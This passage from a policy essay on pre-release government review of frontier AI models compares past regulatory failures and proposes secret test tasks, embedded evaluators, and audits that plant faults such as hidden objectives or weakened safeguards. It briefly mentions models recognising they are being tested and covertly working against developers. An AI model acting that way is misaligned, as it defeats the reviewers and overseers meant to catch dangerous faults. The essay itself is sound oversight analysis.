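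Models also change after the report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets the Code and California's law, covers models it has released and some internal uses. OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is a long time for a company that released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration makes it riskier. That rule could prompt a revision much sooner, but OpenAI judges first whether a change is large enough to count.

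## What kept reviews substantive, and how to build it in for AI

The European Commission can act on a weak model report, but only after the model is released. Most of the older regulators could refuse permission beforehand, and some still missed serious faults. The table compares all nine cases.

| Case | If time runs out | Who tests | Test known in advance? | Power to act | Publication | Did the review change outcomes? |
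|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 30-day window | Developer may release | Federal agencies | No, benchmarks are classified | None in the order, export controls outside it | None | Unknown; officials intervened twice before the framework existed |
| UK AISI and CAISI | No deadline | Government staff | Partly | Advice | UK AISI often, CAISI not since June 2026 | Some repairs, rarely checkable |
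| China's filing | Company must wait | Mostly the company | Largely | Withhold the filing | List of successful filings | Probably for political content, little for dangerous abilities |
| American proposals | Developer may release, in the two that specify | CAISI, NSA or private auditors | Undecided | From none to a block | Varies | Not yet law |
| New chemicals | Production allowed until 2016, wait since | EPA, mostly by modelling | No fixed test | Orders, limits, bans | Decisions and reasons since 2016 | Yes, more often since 2016 |
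| New drugs | Sale allowed until 1962, wait since | Company runs trials, FDA reviews them | Broadly | Refusal, label changes, withdrawal | Reviews of approved drugs | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Company must wait | Mostly Boeing staff | Yes | Refuse the certificate | Little before the crashes | Not for MCAS |
| Volkswagen diesels | Company must wait | Manufacturer, with some official retests | Yes | Refuse the certificate, seek penalties | Test results | Only after road tests |
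| Nimrod | No deadline, aircraft already flying | Manufacturer and MOD | No fixed test | Modify or ground the fleet | None | Not for the fatal hazard |

The authorities had strong powers in all three failures at the bottom of the table. The FAA and the EPA could have refused a certificate, and the MOD could have grounded its own aircraft. They didn't, because the people who could act either did not know about the fault or had not looked at it properly. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department acted within days, but on a jailbreak that Amazon had found.

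The testers who found serious faults could choose their own questions. Frances Kelsey asked for evidence that Merrell had not offered, the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagen's cars outside the laboratory, and UK AISI built its own simulation for GPT-6 Astra.

What happens by default when a review period expires explains less about the quality of reviews than one might expect. The default determined what happened to chemicals and drugs while they waited, but Boeing and Volkswagen also had to wait for permission, and the reviews of their products were still poor.

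Nine cases are also a small and skewed sample. Investigators wrote long reports on the 737 MAX and the Nimrod because people died, and hardly anyone writes one about an ordinary, competent review. The cases are therefore good evidence of how reviews fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

### The clock and the default

The review period should start when the reviewers have everything they need. For a frontier model, that means working access with and without safeguards, the developer's own test results, and the tools the model will use after release. The period should also pause while reviewers wait for the developer to answer a question.

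But reviewers could then call a file incomplete whenever they wanted more time. Kelsey did this with thalidomide, and she was right, but an official with a political motive could hold up a model the same way. The rule therefore needs a published list of what a complete file contains, and a short deadline for rejecting a file as incomplete. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review, which is twice the whole American window for AI. Five working days would suit AI better, though the agency would have to keep someone free to read each file as it arrived.

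If reviewers miss the deadline, an extension lets an agency that has enough staff catch up, as in the earlier queue example. But an extension without a limit can become a ban that nobody has to justify.

An unlimited wait might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on a model's release as an administrative prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone can publish. They think courts would probably uphold approval rules, partly because the procedure can include safeguards for developers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out such safeguards, including a requirement that the censor either grant a licence or go to court within a specified, brief period.

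Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, but a statute could follow *Freedman* anyway. It could allow 30 days for review, then one 30-day extension with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for any further delay. Judges would then have to weigh technical and perhaps classified evidence quickly. Agencies would also be tempted to treat 60 days as the real deadline, so Congress should make them publish how often they use the extension.

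### Enough reviewers, and remedies short of a ban

No default works for long if models arrive faster than staff can review them, as the EPA's backlog shows. Congress could charge AI developers a fee for each submission, so the reviewers' budget would grow with their workload. If a team cost $10 million a year (an invented figure) and completed 12 reviews, a fee of about $830,000 per model would cover it. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a university might need a waiver.

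If fees depend on review speed, as the FDA's did, they put pressure on reviewers to hurry. Fees also do little to help when many models arrive at once. One November 2026 issue of the blogger Zvi's newsletter covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two new Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon. Some of these might fall below a sensible threshold for review, but an agency staffed for an average month would still struggle with the rest.

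Money might not be enough to attract the experts a review agency needs. Two people who contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency would have to recruit from the same small group as these companies.

Reviewers also need remedies between approval and a ban, such as limiting the model to certain customers, switching off a tool, requiring a stronger safeguard, or setting a deadline for an unfinished test. The EPA's orders for new chemicals work this way. Without these options, reviewers will usually approve a model with a moderate fault, because a ban costs the developer a great deal and the reviewers may be wrong.

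Such conditions can turn into private bargaining, as may have happened with GPT-5.6. Each condition should therefore have an expiry date and a clear definition of the result that would lift it. Reviewers would also need time to check that the developer complied. None of these remedies would work on an open model once people had downloaded it.

### Tests, reasons and updates

An AI regulator can publish the risk categories and thresholds but keep the test tasks secret, draw them at random, and replace them regularly. Developers would then have no fixed test to rehearse, unlike Volkswagen.

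Tests are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer may be able to read them in its logs. Reviewers need either an environment the developer cannot observe or enough new tasks to use each one only once. Writing new tasks is expensive, because an expert may need weeks to write a good cyber task.

Developers could fairly object that nobody can challenge a faulty test without seeing it. An agency could publish retired tasks and let an independent panel inspect those still in use. Keeping tasks secret would still not solve evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested.

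The agency should publish its findings and the reasons for its decision at the end of each review, even when it approves the model. Other developers can then learn what the agency expects, and outside researchers can point out mistakes. The agency would have to withhold some details, such as a jailbreak that still works, until the developer fixes the flaw.

Publication could make developers less candid with reviewers. That is a serious problem in a voluntary scheme, where developers can stop taking part, but less so in a compulsory one with penalties for concealment.

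Updates need review too, or the first approval will soon apply only to a model that nobody uses. The developer should not be the only judge of which changes matter. Boeing described MCAS as a minor addition, which helped it avoid close scrutiny. Reviewers could run a short standard screen on every update and begin a full review if the results changed by more than a set amount. They should also check whether a new ability could defeat old safeguards.

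Reviewing updates before release can delay fixes for dangerous faults. A developer that had to wait a month to repair a jailbreak would leave customers exposed for that month. Urgent repairs should therefore go out at once and be reviewed afterwards.

Finally, a regulator needs the power to reopen a decision after release, because some faults appear only when millions of people use a model. It should publish its criteria for doing so, which Commerce had not done when it acted against Fable 5. Businesses that build on a model would bear some of the cost of a sudden withdrawal, so reviewers should start with the mildest remedy that works. Reviewers may also put off hard questions because they can return to them later, as the FDA has done with some drugs.

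### Auditing the reviewer with planted faults

A review process could have all of these features on paper and still miss most faults. An inspector general or another overseer could check for this by working with a developer to submit copies of a model with known faults. One copy might have a hidden objective, another a weakened safeguard, and a third a file that omits a damaging test result. Reviewers would know that such audits happen, but not which submissions were part of one.

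The overseer should mix in some unaltered copies as well. Otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults. The detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which means reviewers could be missing anywhere from about one in eight such faults to more than half. The next table shows how the uncertainty depends on the size of the audit.

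| Planted | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

An agency that found all three of its planted faults would probably announce a perfect record, but three is too small a sample to rule out that it misses most faults.

These intervals also assume that the faults are independent, so twenty variations on one jailbreak would provide little more evidence than a single fault. The 70% average can hide a weakness, because the 14 faults found might include all 10 planted jailbreaks but only 4 of the 10 hidden objectives.

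Auditors can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and reviewers may try harder if they suspect an audit. The detection rate is therefore more useful for tracking changes in one agency's performance than for estimating the danger that remains in approved models.

The overseer should also track each fault after a reviewer finds it. In the Nimrod case, the hazard was already on the list, but the project team classed it as tolerable. If reviewers find 14 of 20 faults but managers act on only 7, the review as a whole stops 35% of the faults.

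An audit like this would use computing time, expert labour and some of the agency's scarce review slots. The altered copies could also be dangerous if they leaked. An agency could start with doctored files and weakened safeguards, which take fewer resources to make than a new hidden objective.

### Should approval protect a developer in court?

A company whose product has passed a government review will want to tell a jury so. Three Supreme Court cases on medical products show that American law has no single rule for how much that should count.

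In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court let her state-law claims proceed. It observed that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on this kind of review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval, and that finding a device equivalent did not establish that it was safe.

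*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. This device had gone through the full approval process, and the Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred his claims about its design and label. Congress had forbidden states to add their own requirements for medical devices, and the Court held that full approval imposed federal requirements specific to the device. Patients could still sue a manufacturer that had broken those requirements.

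Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug and its label after a review at least as demanding as the one in *Riegel*, but the Supreme Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had written no clause for prescription drugs like the one that blocked the suit in *Riegel*, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

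Protection in court therefore depends on what Congress writes into law as well as on how deep the review is. The executive order of June 2026 gives developers no basis for protection like that in *Riegel*, since no statute backs it and it does not require officials to approve anything. Congress could create such protection for a compulsory review, and developers have some good arguments for it. In *Riegel*, the Court pointed out that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom the product helped. Developers would also face one federal standard instead of fifty state standards, and would have a reason to submit their models willingly.

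The best reply is in *Wyeth*, where the Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about them, and that lawsuits could uncover hazards the agency had missed. AI reviewers are in a similar position but have far less experience.

A shield could also undo most of the benefit of government review by leading developers to do less testing of their own. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer that fears lawsuits catches 80% of serious faults in its own tests, and government reviewers catch 70% of the rest. Only 6% of faults reach the public, compared with 20% without review. If the developer had a shield and caught only 40%, 18% would get past the same reviewers, almost as many as with neither a shield nor review. If the developer caught only 30%, the figure would be 21%, and the public would be worse off than if the government had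 never become involved.

Congress should therefore not give developers a general shield from liability. It could let them use a review as evidence that they took reasonable care, but only for the version and the risk that reviewers tested, and only if the developer had not withheld information. Even this would make a weak sign-off more valuable to a developer, so Congress would be wise to wait until audits show that the reviewers are good. OpenAI does not ask for a blanket shield in its blueprint either, according to Khan's analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, but it states the principle of liability without turning it into a workable rule.

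### Evaluators inside the companies

A review window before release comes too late to catch some problems, and no default or fee can fix that. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The danger may also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, can look at both.

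Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match him. Agreeing on what the evaluators could publish was harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

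Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Newer evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

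An earlier arrangement between METR and Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details would have shown other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide would give the same one. Because METR had the right to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, readers can at least discount them accordingly.

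METR was still able to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and their tasks are narrower:

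- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

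Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that these projects are useful but fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions on Apollo's work that the article cites come from Apollo's own announcement. OpenAI did agree that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

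With this kind of access, outside reviewers found several faults in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week pilot last summer. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the public saw only a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The weakness is that the companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens. Money will become a bigger issue as the work grows. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the investment, concedes that there is no settled system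 for funding independent evaluators and no standard for their access. A law could fix both by guaranteeing access and having a public body assign the evaluators.

### Audits and disclosure under state law

Some states have avoided a queue altogether. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose information about new models and report serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for approval. *Trust but Verify* explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and gives officials ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

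This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against testing itself, since an agency can update its tests without a new law. Disclosure also depends on someone outside the company being able to check whether its published claims are true.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. Auditors can examine a company's records and procedures throughout the year, including how it uses models internally. But if they only check whether the company follows a framework it wrote itself, the company can pass easily by writing a vague one. California's auditor registry can help developers and the public find auditors and check their credentials, but being listed does not prove that an auditor can find a hidden fault. Requiring applicants to find deliberately planted faults would be a good test for admission to the registry.

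States can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has tested yet. A lawsuit like this can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary evaluator might never see, but it comes too late for anyone already harmed.

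### The case against any compulsory wait

If evaluators can work inside companies all year and courts can act after release, it is reasonable to ask why a finished model should wait at all. The delay is certain to keep the model from people who would have used it to repair software or develop medicines, but it helps only if reviewers find something the developer missed. Large companies can also bear the wait more easily than small ones.

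Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch. Suppose, as in the illustration at the start, that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and each review delays a release by a month. If reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous models, 100 months of delay prevent 3.5 dangerous releases, so the reviews are worthwhile if one such release does more harm than about 29 months of delay to a typical model. If reviewers catch only 10%, that threshold rises to 200 months.

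This calculation is rough. It leaves out safe models that reviewers block by mistake, which makes the wait look better than it is, and faults that developers fix because they expect a review, which makes the wait look worse than it is. A month's delay also does less harm than it seems to, because customers still have the previous model and many developers would have started with a limited release anyway.

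A 29-month delay would be hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot but easy to justify for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, where even 200 months might be acceptable. The objection is therefore convincing against delaying every new model, but not against delaying the few with the most dangerous abilities.

Even for those few, the wait protects people only while no equivalent model is available elsewhere, such as an open model that anyone can download. In July, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 was still less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American models. As long as that gap lasts, delaying a release by a month gives defenders that much longer to prepare.
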